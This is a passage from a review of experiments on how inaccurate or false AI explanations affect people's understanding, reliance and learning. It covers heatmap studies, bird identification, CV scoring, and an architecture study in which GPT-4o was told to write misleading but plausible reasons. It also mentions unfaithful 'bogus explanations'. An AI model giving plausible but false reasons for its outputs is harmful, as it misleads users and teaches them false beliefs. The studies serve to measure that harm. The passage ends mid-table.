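In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, while people who would have been guessing anyway could not have scored much lower. The average loss of 14.6 points at 70% therefore understates the harm to people who could have worked out the rule and overstates it for everyone else.

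The researchers also asked participants what pattern the AI used. At the two higher levels of accuracy, about a third or fewer named the peaks and valleys, and almost nobody did at the two lower levels. Even among the 23 accurate predictors in the fully accurate group, only 12 named the true rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers across the experiment included the curve's overall trend and how much it varied. Some of the nine may have learned to match shapes to labels without being able to say what they were matching. This is plausible because the pattern is abstract and people have no everyday words for it.

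The 85% group showed the opposite mismatch, as nine of the 17 people who named the rule scored below 80%. They may have known what to look for but had trouble finding it under a misplaced heatmap. The way the answers were coded may also explain the mismatch, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as naming the rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas and never mentioned the shape of the curve, so they may not have understood how to use a heatmap.

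People's sense of understanding fell much less than their scores. With fully accurate explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% accuracy and 37% at 55%, where participants were close to guessing. Higher ratings of the explanations consistently went with better prediction only in the fully accurate group (r = 0.28 to 0.43), and mainly among those who predicted well. At lower accuracy, most correlations were near zero. A company that asked its users whether they understood its AI would get many positive answers even if its explanations were too inaccurate to learn from.

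### Comparing real explanation methods

Earlier researchers had looked for a link between accuracy and understanding by comparing existing explanation methods. They scored each method's accuracy by computation, then tested whether people did better with the higher-scoring methods, and found little or no link.

The largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), recruited 1,150 people. Participants saw images with an AI's outputs and heatmaps from one of six methods, then predicted its outputs on new images without heatmaps. In one task, the AI told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another it sorted leaves from two plant families, and in a third it often confused two species of fox. Some participants instead saw no heatmaps, and others saw heatmaps from a program that marks eye-catching regions of a picture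 without using any information about the AI. The table averages the three rounds of testing.

| Task | No heatmap | Heatmap unrelated to the AI | Best of the six methods | Worst of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | 65.6% (Saliency) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | 79.6% (GradInput) |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (Saliency) | 53.7% (Grad-CAM) |

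Heatmaps helped in two tasks, but no method reliably helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM, which colours broad regions of an image by their influence on the output, did best on wolves and worst on foxes. Differences in accuracy, which Colin and colleagues measured with a removal score called Deletion, did not explain this. In the tasks where heatmaps helped, the least helpful methods were among the most accurate by this measure. The overall relationship between accuracy and helpfulness was weak and possibly negative, but with only six methods per task, one or two unusual methods could have produced it.

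Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when users need to know more than where to look. A heatmap can mark a fox's ears without revealing whether the AI responds to their shape, their size or something else. The heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The same limit could explain why so many of Baer's participants failed with perfectly accurate heatmaps, which showed them the right stretch of curve but not that its peaks and valleys mattered. In an older experiment, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

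Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 non-experts judge whether an AI had labelled a photograph correctly. Each heatmap was scored by how much it overlapped with a region that people had drawn, like the scores based on tumour outlines. These scores accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy (r = −0.12 to 0.22). But the model may not have relied on the region people drew, so the result is weak evidence on whether accurate explanations help.

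Nguyen and colleagues' participants could also see the object, and were often right when the heatmap missed it. On a broad mix of photographs, people who saw only the AI's label and confidence were right 72.4% of the time. With heatmaps from two methods, accuracy was 72.6% and 73.9%. With a third kind of heatmap, from a program that outlines the main object without consulting the AI, it was 72.1%. The differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the information about the model helped people.

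*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Participants saw three images from a category, such as a type of animal or object, with heatmaps from one of three methods. They then estimated what percentage of the category's images the AI classified correctly. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Yet Guided Backpropagation had the best result on four of seven computed scores, including two of the three that measure accuracy. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or in satisfaction with the explanations.

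Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates for categories whose heatmaps scored higher on accuracy. They tested each method separately, so differences in style between methods could not affect the results. Three accuracy scores and three methods made nine tests. Higher accuracy went with better estimates in two tests and worse estimates in two others, while the remaining five showed no reliable link. The four significant results are shaky, because there were only 12 categories and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between categories, some of which may be easier to judge whatever the heatmap.

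### Why the comparisons found so little

Real explanation methods differ in appearance as well as accuracy. Grad-CAM produces soft patches of colour, Guided Backpropagation traces edges, and LIME picks out whole sections of an image, and each style may suit some tasks better than others. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), 62 people judged whether faces were happy or angry from only the pixels that a method had ranked highest. They did best with Guided Backpropagation, probably because the edges of a mouth or an eyebrow are easy to recognise. The model's accuracy on the same partial faces gave no clear ranking of the methods. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, people did better with the broad patches of Grad-CAM. If style affects people's performance this much, it can hide an effect of accuracy.

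The differences in accuracy were also often small. On Insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highlighted pixels first, the three methods in Kares and colleagues' study scored between 0.85 and 0.90. Baer and colleagues could not establish the effect of a 15-point reduction in accuracy, even with 51 people per group and nothing else varied. The scales differ, but a study with about 30 people per group, as Colin and colleagues had, would probably miss a real effect if the methods it compared had close scores.

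Baer and colleagues add that people can make sense of images without an explanation. This applies well to Nguyen and colleagues' photographs but less well to two of Colin and colleagues' tasks, one with huskies and wolves and the other with foxes. Colin and colleagues chose the images for these tasks so that the AI was wrong half the time. Someone who relied on recognising the animal would have predicted the AI's answer correctly only 50% of the time.

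Because of these problems, the missing correlation is weak evidence that accuracy does not matter to users. But real methods will always differ in style as well as accuracy, so a developer choosing between them today may not find that people learn most from the one with the best accuracy score.

### Is there a threshold?

Baer and colleagues interpret their results as a threshold. They suggest that people can tolerate some inaccuracy, but that understanding collapses somewhere between 100% and 70% accuracy, and further inaccuracy makes little difference. The main evidence is that scores were clearly lower at 70% accuracy than at 100%, and hardly changed between 70% and 55%.

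But scores of 54.4% and 52.5% are already close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they could hardly fall further. If every 15-point reduction in explanation accuracy lowered prediction scores by seven points until people were guessing, a group that began at 69% would fall to 62%, then 55%, then 50%. The observed averages were 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, so a steady decline that stops at chance fits about as well as a threshold does. If the decline is steady, improving an explanation from 85% to 100% accuracy would help as much as improving one from 70% to 85%, whereas if there is a threshold, it might not help at all.

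The other measures are inconsistent about where a threshold would lie. People named the true rule about as often with 85% accurate explanations as with fully accurate ones, which suggests that the collapse in understanding comes below 85%. During training, however, only the group given fully accurate explanations rose reliably above chance, by the seventh curve, which suggests that 85% accuracy already slows learning.

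The scores could also have two humps because each participant either learns the rule or doesn't. A participant who suspects that peaks mean Class A will sometimes see a misplaced heatmap highlight part of a curve that seems to contradict her, and she may drop the right idea. If so, accuracy affects a person's chances of finding the rule, and the accuracy level at which most people fail would depend on how many training curves they see and how simple the rule is. Each group saw equally accurate heatmaps in training and testing, so the experiment cannot distinguish failing to learn the rule from failing to apply it. Researchers could test this by training people on accurate heatmaps and testing them on inaccurate ones.

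Developers should not treat 70% as a general minimum, because the figure depends on how accuracy is calculated. Another common measure divides the number of points shared by the heatmap and the true region by the number covered by either one. At 70% overlap, that gives 21/39, or 54%. The 70% figure also applies to only one kind of error, a single highlighted block shifted sideways. Even at 55%, the midpoint of the true region was just inside the highlighted area, whereas a real method might scatter its errors or miss the region entirely. Errors in verbal explanations may have different effects. The loan applicant who reads four true reasons and an invented one could learn four true things about the lender but also come to believe something false.

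Every group in the experiment saw explanations, so the results do not show whether the 70% heatmaps were useless or did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. Colin and colleagues argue from their unrelated heatmaps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and a review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), repeats the claim, but their data give it only limited support. Compared with no heatmap, the unrelated ones lowered prediction scores by about 3 points for wolves and 4 for foxes, but raised them by nearly 2 for leaves. With about 30 people per group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

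A further limit is that the simulated AI was always right. The peak or valley defined the true class and also determined the AI's label, so an explanation that was accurate about the model was automatically correct about the task. Real models can be wrong, or right for bad reasons. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the accuracy of the model and of the explanation separately. Their classifiers judged 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets correctly, and the explanations highlighted either the words that drove each output or random words. But they measured trust and self-rated understanding, and did not ask participants to predict what the classifier would do.

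Colin and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves comes closer to testing this. The AI was wrong on half of the images shown and relied on the background, so an accurate heatmap would highlight snow or grass rather than anything that distinguishes a wolf from a dog. Participants who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps still predicted the AI's outputs correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for those who had seen no heatmaps. People can evidently learn how a model works from explanations that would teach them nothing true about the subject. However, the least helpful of the six methods improved predictions by only 4 percentage points.

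## What do people learn from a wrong explanation of a right answer?

When an AI gives a right answer with a false reason, a user may remember the reason and apply it later. Spitzer and colleagues tested for this in their architecture experiment. When participants later worked without the AI, those who had read incorrect explanations classified buildings about as well as those who had seen only the AI's answers, and better than those who had never had an AI. They described the styles less accurately than those who had seen only the answers, but the evidence for this difference is modest.

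### Teaching building styles with false reasons

The experiment used three architectural styles that non-experts easily confuse. All 160 participants, who lived in the United States and took part online, first read a correct description of each. Art Nouveau buildings have curving, asymmetrical shapes inspired by nature. Art Deco buildings have angular vertical lines, stepped shapes and strong colour contrasts. Georgian buildings are symmetrical and use brick, stone and wood, often with a fan-shaped window above the door.

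Participants then classified six photographs as a pre-test. For the next twelve photographs, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 40. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw it with an incorrect explanation. The AI's answer was always right, and participants could reopen the style descriptions throughout this phase. Everyone then classified six new photographs without the AI and described each style in their own words. The session took about 15 minutes.

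GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote both kinds of explanation, in no more than three sentences each. For the incorrect kind, the researchers told it to mislead the reader by pointing to things that were really in the photograph but did not support its answer. An invented pair of examples for an Art Nouveau house shows the difference:

- Correct: "The curving window frames and asymmetrical front are typical of Art Nouveau."
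- Incorrect: "The strong vertical lines and contrasting colours are typical of Art Nouveau."

The house may well have vertical lines, so a participant could not catch the error by looking at the photograph and would have to remember or reopen the description of Art Nouveau. The incorrect explanation makes a false claim about architecture, and neither explanation is necessarily accurate about how GPT-4o chose its answer.

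### Classifying buildings without the AI

The table shows the share of photographs that each group classified correctly. Guessing would score 33%. Each pre-test figure is the group's post-test score minus its published gain.

| Group | Pre-test | Twelve photographs with support | Post-test without AI | Gain from pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 54% | 60.83% | 51.25% | −2.9 points |
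| Answer only | about 52% | 87.92% | 65.42% | 13.8 points |
| Answer and correct explanation | about 59% | 92.50% | 72.50% | 13.7 points |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | about 52% | 86.04% | 63.33% | 11.2 points |

The AI was right on all twelve supported photographs, so participants could have scored 100% by following it. Those shown incorrect explanations went against its answer 14% of the time, compared with 7.5% for those shown correct explanations. This difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .021). The difference between participants shown incorrect explanations and those shown only the AI's answers was not significant (p = .293).

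On the post-test, people who had read correct explanations scored 9.2 points higher than those who had read incorrect ones, a difference of about half a photograph out of the six each person saw. The corrected p-value was .085. In their preprint, Spitzer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, so they called this result significant and concluded that incorrect explanations had reduced people's ability to do the task. In the journal version, published in November 2025, they report the same scores but call the difference a trend and conclude that the data do not support the hypothesis. The journal abstract still presents the loss of ability as a finding.

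Even the p-value of .085 may be too low. The researchers made three comparisons and used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three. They appear to have only doubled it, from .043, and tripling it would give about .13. Tripling instead of doubling would also raise the p-value for the supported photographs from .021 to about .03, still below the usual threshold of .05.

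The correct-explanation group also started 6.7 points ahead of the incorrect-explanation group on the pre-test, before either had seen the AI. Participants were assigned at random, so this gap arose by chance, and the four groups' pre-test scores did not differ significantly. But the two groups' gains differed by only 2.5 points (p = .971). Adjusting for pre-test scores would probably put the effect between 2.5 and 9.2 points.

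Incorrect explanations also did no detectable harm compared with answers alone. Post-test scores differed by 2.1 points (p = .356), but the test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 9. A study of this size could easily have missed a harmful effect.

People who read incorrect explanations scored 12.1 points higher than people who had no AI. The researchers tested only for harm, using a one-sided test that gave p = .986. A two-sided test on the same data would give p of about .03 before correction, in favour of the people who read incorrect explanations. They probably did better because they had seen twelve buildings, each labelled with the right style. The AI's answers alone produced as large a gain as answers with correct explanations, so people may have learned mostly from the labelled examples.

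Spitzer and colleagues put more weight on how far scores fell once the AI was gone. Scores fell by 22.7 points for people who had been given incorrect explanations, 22.5 for those given only answers, and 20.0 for those given correct explanations. Much of each fall reflects the loss of an AI that was always right. It does not show that people forgot what they had learned, since all three groups still did better than on the pre-test.

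### Describing the styles

The written descriptions give the clearest sign of harm. A language model compared each one with the correct description participants read at the start and scored it from 0 to 5. Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (0.755, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then converted the average scores to percentages.

| Group | Description score | Incorrect-explanation group compared with this group |
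|---|---|---|
| No AI | 57.20% | 2.6 points lower (p = .241) |
| Answer only | 62.38% | 7.8 points lower (p = .046) |
| Answer and correct explanation | 60.00% | 5.4 points lower (p = .104) |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 54.58% | – |

Only the comparison with answers alone is significant, and it is barely so. Correct explanations did not raise scores above those for answers alone either, which is surprising if people were learning about architecture from the explanations. The answer-only group may have happened to include people who were good at describing buildings. The pre-test included no written descriptions, so it could not reveal this.

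The scores also don't show whether people believed the false explanations. Errors and omissions counted alike under the scoring instructions, so a participant who wrote very little could score as badly as one who wrote something false. One person, who wrote that Art Deco "seems very old style", averaged 1.66 out of 5. Another, whose answers repeated much of the original descriptions' wording, averaged 4.33, which may reflect a good memory for text more than an understanding of buildings.

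The evidence would be stronger if participants repeated the specific errors they had read, such as that Art Nouveau buildings have angular lines. The researchers published all the participants' answers, so others could look for these errors. If the errors were more common in the incorrect-explanation group, that would show people had learned the false reasons. If that group's answers were only shorter or vaguer, the explanations might have distracted or confused people without teaching them anything false.

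### A missed benefit or a lasting harm?

The researchers call their result a "misinformation effect", which could mean either that readers of false explanations miss out on what a good explanation would have taught them, or that they end up knowing less than if they had read no explanation. The difference matters to anyone designing a tutoring program whose explanations are sometimes wrong. If readers only miss a benefit, showing them unreliable explanations does little harm compared with showing none, but if they end up knowing less, the program should give its answer without an explanation unless it can check the explanation.

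The experiment gives little evidence that incorrect explanations made people worse at recognising the styles. Post-test scores were highest after correct explanations, and about the same after incorrect explanations as after none. This suggests that incorrect explanations failed to help rather than did harm, but it is unclear whether correct explanations helped either, because people who read them improved no more from pre-test to post-test than people who saw only answers. The descriptions give tentative evidence that incorrect explanations made people worse at describing the styles, because the group that read them did worse at this than the group with no explanations.

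### Why false reasons might stick

Spitzer and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. In Sweller's 1988 theory, people can hold only a little information in mind at once, so effort spent on one part of a task leaves less for learning. Someone trying to reconcile a false explanation with a photograph and a half-remembered description might have little attention left for the building.

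After the post-test, participants rated how demanding the task had been. Average ratings, converted to percentages, were 33.58% with incorrect explanations and 28.33% with correct ones. People who reported a higher load also tended to score lower on the post-test, though the link was weak (p = .097). Even taken at face value, the researchers' estimate implies that the 5.25-point difference in load would lower scores by only about 1 percentage point, out of a gap of 9.2. The group with no AI reported the highest load (35.42%) without reading any explanations. Because the ratings came after the test, doing badly on it may also have made the task feel harder.

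The other mechanism is the misinformation effect, known from research on memory. In 1978 Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a road accident and then asked them questions, some of which mentioned the wrong road sign. People who read the misleading question were more likely to misremember which sign they had seen. Participants in the architecture experiment likewise read true descriptions before false explanations. But they had to form a general rule about a building style, which they could test on each new photograph, whereas Loftus's participants were recalling a single event.

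People can also continue to be influenced by a false statement after reading a retraction, as Ecker and colleagues reported in 2011. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. If it also applies to AI explanations, a company that discovered its system had been giving false reasons could not undo the damage by sending users a notice. The architecture experiment does not test this, because the researchers did not correct the explanations before the post-test. They could test it by telling half the participants that the explanations were wrong before giving everyone the post-test.

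### Learning an AI's mistakes

The evidence that people pick up an AI's wrong answers is stronger. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and half learned the opposite rule. Everyone had to pass a practice round. The AI labelled each sample positive or negative without giving reasons. Its labels were all correct except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always labelled wrongly.

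In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI's labels and then 25 without them, while 99 others worked alone throughout. In another, 98 people used the AI for 40 samples and then worked alone for 40, while 99 did the reverse. The table gives the error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI | Errors without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
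| 199 people | AI first, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 199 people | Alone throughout | – | 6%, then 5% |
| 197 people | AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 197 people | Alone first, then AI | 37% | 7% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was gone, although they knew the rule and rarely misclassified other kinds of sample. People who practised alone first were also affected, and their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the AI's labels appeared. Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to avoid them, as 81% of participants in the 197-person experiment said they had noticed.

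Some results suggest that people had learned something from the AI's labels, although Vicente and Matute consider that some of the later errors may also have come from people needing time to start judging samples carefully again. During the unaided phase, people extended the AI's mistake to a kind of sample it had never labelled, with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not settle. Of five such samples, people who had used the AI gave an average of 2.91 the label that matched its mistake, compared with 2.15 for people who had always worked alone. In the 197-person experiment, the averages were 3.72 for those who had already used the AI and 2.65 for those who had not.

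This experiment measured the AI's particular error, so it can show what people learned from the AI more clearly than the architecture scores can. The results also fit the idea that people learn more from an AI's answers than from its reasons. The AI's wrong answers led participants to give wrong answers later, whereas participants who saw right answers with false reasons still became better at classifying buildings. But the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The diagnostic AI made the same mistake every time, while the false explanations of buildings could use features from either of the other two styles and may have contradicted one another. An AI that always gave the same false reason might harm learning more.

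Warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments in which some participants were told about the AI's errors before they began. Of the 175 students in the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The table again covers only the samples that the AI always got wrong.

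| What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Neither statement | 29% | 19% |

The group that read neither statement closely repeated the earlier pattern. The two statements mean the same thing, but people who read the one about wrong recommendations made the fewest errors. However, the differences between the groups after the AI was removed were not statistically significant, so this experiment alone does not establish that a warning changes what people learn. In the second experiment, a general message that AI can make errors and be biased reduced how much of the bias people acquired. The third experiment added a group that worked without the AI throughout. The warning gave some protection, but people who used the AI still made more errors than that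 group.

Other research suggests that the effect extends beyond tissue samples. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. This happened in several kinds of task and with several algorithms, including a widely used image generator.

It is less clear how long such learning lasts, because people in the architecture and tissue experiments worked without the AI only minutes after using it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that longer exposure to false explanations could entrench misunderstandings, but it would also give people more chances to notice that the explanations don't fit. A case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, followed clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions during their work. The clinicians' decisions changed,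 and the researchers believe they had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. If so, people can pick up a model's criteria without reading any explanation.

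## How do inaccurate explanations change reliance, and when do users notice them?

Users usually see an AI's explanation together with its advice, so a false explanation can affect both their decision and what they learn. The advice and the explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| Advice | Explanation | What the user should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Follow the advice | The user distrusts the AI and rejects good advice |
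| Right | Wrong | Follow the advice | The user notices the bad explanation and rejects good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Reject the advice | The explanation makes a mistake look well supported |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reject the advice | The user notices neither mistake |

The bird-identification study by Morrison and colleagues tested all four combinations of correct and incorrect advice and explanations on the same people. It counted an explanation as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. A correct explanation of wrong advice therefore supports the mistake. These labels do not show whether an explanation was accurate about the model.

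### Four cases in one experiment

The 136 participants came from birding and conservation groups and from an online panel. They first took a test on six birds. A clustering method then divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. For each of the twelve pictures in the main task, participants named the bird, clicked a button to see the AI's answer and explanation, and named the bird again, without ever learning whether they were right.

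As an explanation, 69 participants saw a one-sentence description of a bird, for example that it had a yellow belly, black stripes on its breast and a grey head. The other 67 saw three photographs that a program had picked as most similar to the picture, without the names of the species. The researchers checked the sentences against a field guide. They counted a set of photographs as incorrect if at least two of the three showed a different species from the one the AI had named. In one case the AI correctly named a Nashville Warbler, but the photographs showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

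The researchers selected from 1,864 images, of which the AI had correctly named 86%. They showed each participant twelve images, only six of which the AI had named correctly, so it was much less reliable in the study than on the full set.

The table shows how relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, both defined earlier, changed when the explanation was correct rather than incorrect.

| Participants and explanations | AI right, person first wrong: switched to the AI's answer | AI wrong, person first right: kept their own answer |
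|---|---|---|
| Experts, photographs | 16 points more often (p = .10) | 28 points less often (p < .001) |
| Experts, sentences | Small difference | 9 points more often (p = .41) |
| Non-experts, photographs | 26 points more often (p = .01) | No significant difference |
| Non-experts, sentences | 3 points more often (p = .68) | No significant difference |

The largest effect was on experts who had named the bird correctly before seeing wrong advice. They kept their answer 57% of the time when the photographs were incorrect and 29% when the photographs were correct. One passage of the paper states the reverse, but the paper's percentages and regression both support the result given here.

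Morrison and colleagues suggest that people responded to whether the three photographs showed the same species. The AI looks certain when they do and unsure when they don't. The incorrect sets mixed species in 90% of cases where the AI's advice was right and in 40% of cases where it was wrong.

Some photographs counted as incorrect explanations may also have helped experts directly. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee Warblers. The study counts that explanation as incorrect because it does not match the AI's answer, but the photographs would have confirmed the answer of an expert who had already named a Tennessee Warbler.

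Correct photographs thus made experts follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The gain of 16 points on right advice was smaller than the loss of 28 points on wrong advice, so on these figures experts distinguished good advice from bad slightly better when the photographs were incorrect. Morrison and colleagues' summary measure, which they call Deception of Reliance, hides this. It treats the two differences as the sides of a right-angled triangle and reports the length of the third side:

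Deception of Reliance = √(0.16² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.32

Squaring removes the signs, so the result would be the same if incorrect photographs had harmed experts on both measures.

### What non-experts had to lose

| Participants and explanations | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, sentences | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |
| Non-experts, sentences | 6% | 46% |
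| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |

The AI alone scored 50%, and so would anyone who always followed it. Experts working with the AI outscored both experts alone and the AI alone, a result known as complementary performance. Non-experts did not achieve this. With correct explanations they scored 49%, which suggests they followed almost all the advice. Their accuracy fell to 43% with incorrect sentences and 37% with incorrect photographs.

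Non-experts lost accuracy mostly by rejecting good advice. These percentages amount to only 21 correct first answers across the sentence group and 25 across the photograph group, and relative self-reliance counts only those where the AI was wrong. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether explanations lead non-experts to abandon a right answer.

The evidence on incorrect sentences is mixed. They made little difference to how often non-experts switched to right advice, but final accuracy was 6 points lower with them, and a regression suggested that correctness mattered more for non-experts than for experts (p = .05). Any effect was probably smaller than with photographs because the sentences were short and generic, and Morrison and colleagues point out that many would have fitted several species. A participant who does not know whether a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head cannot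 tell that a sentence about its head is wrong, but anyone can see when three photographs show birds of different colours.

### Confident wording and thinking style

The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some used "might be" and "appears to be", and some used neither. Each participant saw one explanation of each kind in each of the four cases. The wording had no detectable effect on how often people followed correct advice (p = .77 for sentences and .79 for photographs) or resisted wrong advice (p = .58 and .86).

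Each participant saw only four birds with each kind of wording, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result also differs from that of Calisto and colleagues, who studied radiologists reading mammograms and concluded that the best tone depends on the reader's expertise. When asked which wording they preferred, 31 of the 136 birders wanted it to match the AI's confidence in its answer. The experiment could not test this because it assigned the wording without regard to confidence.

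Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, looked at whether cognitive style, a person's tendency to think in words or in pictures, made a difference. They measured it with a questionnaire. The work appears to re-analyse the same participants, since the group sizes and test scores are identical. Among people who read sentences, those with a verbal style scored 64% with correct explanations and 51% with incorrect ones, while those with a visual style scored 50% and 44%. Incorrect text may lower scores more for people who rely more on text.

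These comparisons are tentative because the 69 people who read sentences were divided among four style groups, averaging about 17 people each, and Spitzer and colleagues counted results with p below 0.1 as significant. Participants with a stronger visual style followed correct advice more often (p = .019), but they also gave up correct answers more often when the AI was wrong (p = .049). They may have been more willing to follow the AI in general, so this is weak evidence that a visual style helps people judge explanations.

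### When bad reasons raise trust and when they lower it

Other experiments have given people empty, random or false reasons, with conflicting results. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a reason but contained no information. Trust was about as high with placebic explanations as with real ones, but with around ten people per group, the study could have missed a substantial difference.

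Cabitza and colleagues paired correct advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations. They also found that the explanations influenced participants, who did not check the advice for themselves. They call this a halo effect.

Nourani and colleagues (2019) found the opposite. When an image classifier's explanations highlighted parts of the image that made no sense to a person, participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy. Papenmeier and colleagues also found that adding low-fidelity explanations, which highlighted random words in tweets, could lower trust. According to Morrison and colleagues' summary of that study, this happened with the classifier that was right about three-quarters of the time. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did.

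The difference may depend on whether people can see that the reason is bad. Anyone can see that a random word does not make a tweet offensive, or that a patch of background does not make an animal a cat. An empty sentence doesn't contradict anything the reader can see. People can find a false step in a logic puzzle, but it takes work. The bird study fits this pattern, since mismatched photographs changed behaviour more than sentences did. So does the architecture experiment in the previous section, where the false reasons were hard to spot and people still followed most of the advice.

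This explanation is still a conjecture, because the experiments differed in other ways. Eiband and Papenmeier measured trust, Nourani asked people to estimate the system's accuracy, and Morrison observed whether people changed their answers. A direct test would give everyone the same advice with equally false reasons and vary only how easy it is to see that they are false.

If the conjecture is right, people penalise implausible explanations rather than inaccurate ones. An accurate heatmap showing that a classifier relied on the snow behind a wolf would lower users' trust in the classifier, perhaps deservedly. Spillner and colleagues' "bogus explanations", which are plausible but unfaithful, would raise no suspicion because nothing users can see contradicts them.

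### Wrong scores with matching reasons

An explanation can also contain a clue that the advice is wrong. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), tested whether people use such clues. The 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw a suitability score from 0% to 100% for each applicant, then gave their own rating. Three scores were accurate, judged against the ratings of six graduate students of occupational psychology, and three were 40% too low. The accurate scores appeared in one block and the low ones in another, in random order.

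Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five factors had affected the score: work experience, type of education, final grade, office software skills and English. Each bar could take a value from −2 to +2. When the score was too low, the researchers also lowered the bars by one or two points. One applicant was fluent in English and had an above-average grade, but the chart showed both counting against her. Participants could have noticed that something was wrong by comparing the chart with the CV on the same page.

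The experiment varied the accuracy of the output but did not separately vary the accuracy of the explanation. The bars always matched the score, so the experiment covers only two of the four cases: right advice with right reasons, and wrong advice with wrong reasons. In the second case, the reasons are wrong about the applicant. If a real system had undervalued her English, the same chart would have accurately shown how it reached its score.

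| | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| "The algorithm returned a value that I expected" (1 = agree, 5 = disagree) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Average distance between the participant's rating and the score | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

Participants evidently noticed something wrong with the low scores, since they found them less expected, trusted them less and moved further from them. Explanations did not make the errors more surprising, although Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that they would. Participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the low scores than those who did not (p = .003). Explanations made no difference for accurate scores.

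The effect was small, with having an explanation accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the low scores. It came from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had mentioned the possibility in their plan. About 40% of participants had experience selecting applicants, and taking this into account did not change the main results.

The explanations changed what people did but not how much they said they trusted the system. They also raised people's sense of understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

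Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation may have convinced participants, whatever it contained. The content could equally have convinced them, because the chart gave several specific reasons to think less of the applicant. Showing an empty explanation beside the low scores would separate these possibilities. Another group could see the low score with correct bars, which would openly contradict it. If people in that group still stayed close to the score, they were probably not reading the chart.

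### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who follow wrong advice are often making a reasonable choice about effort. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

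Suppose a right answer earns a bonus of 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. A user who always accepts the AI's answer earns 8 cents on average. If checking always leads to the right answer, it raises this to 10 cents, so checking is worthwhile only if the user minds the effort less than losing 2 cents.

| Task | Effort of solving it alone | Effort of checking the explanation | Worth checking without an explanation? | Worth checking with one? |
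|---|---|---|---|---|
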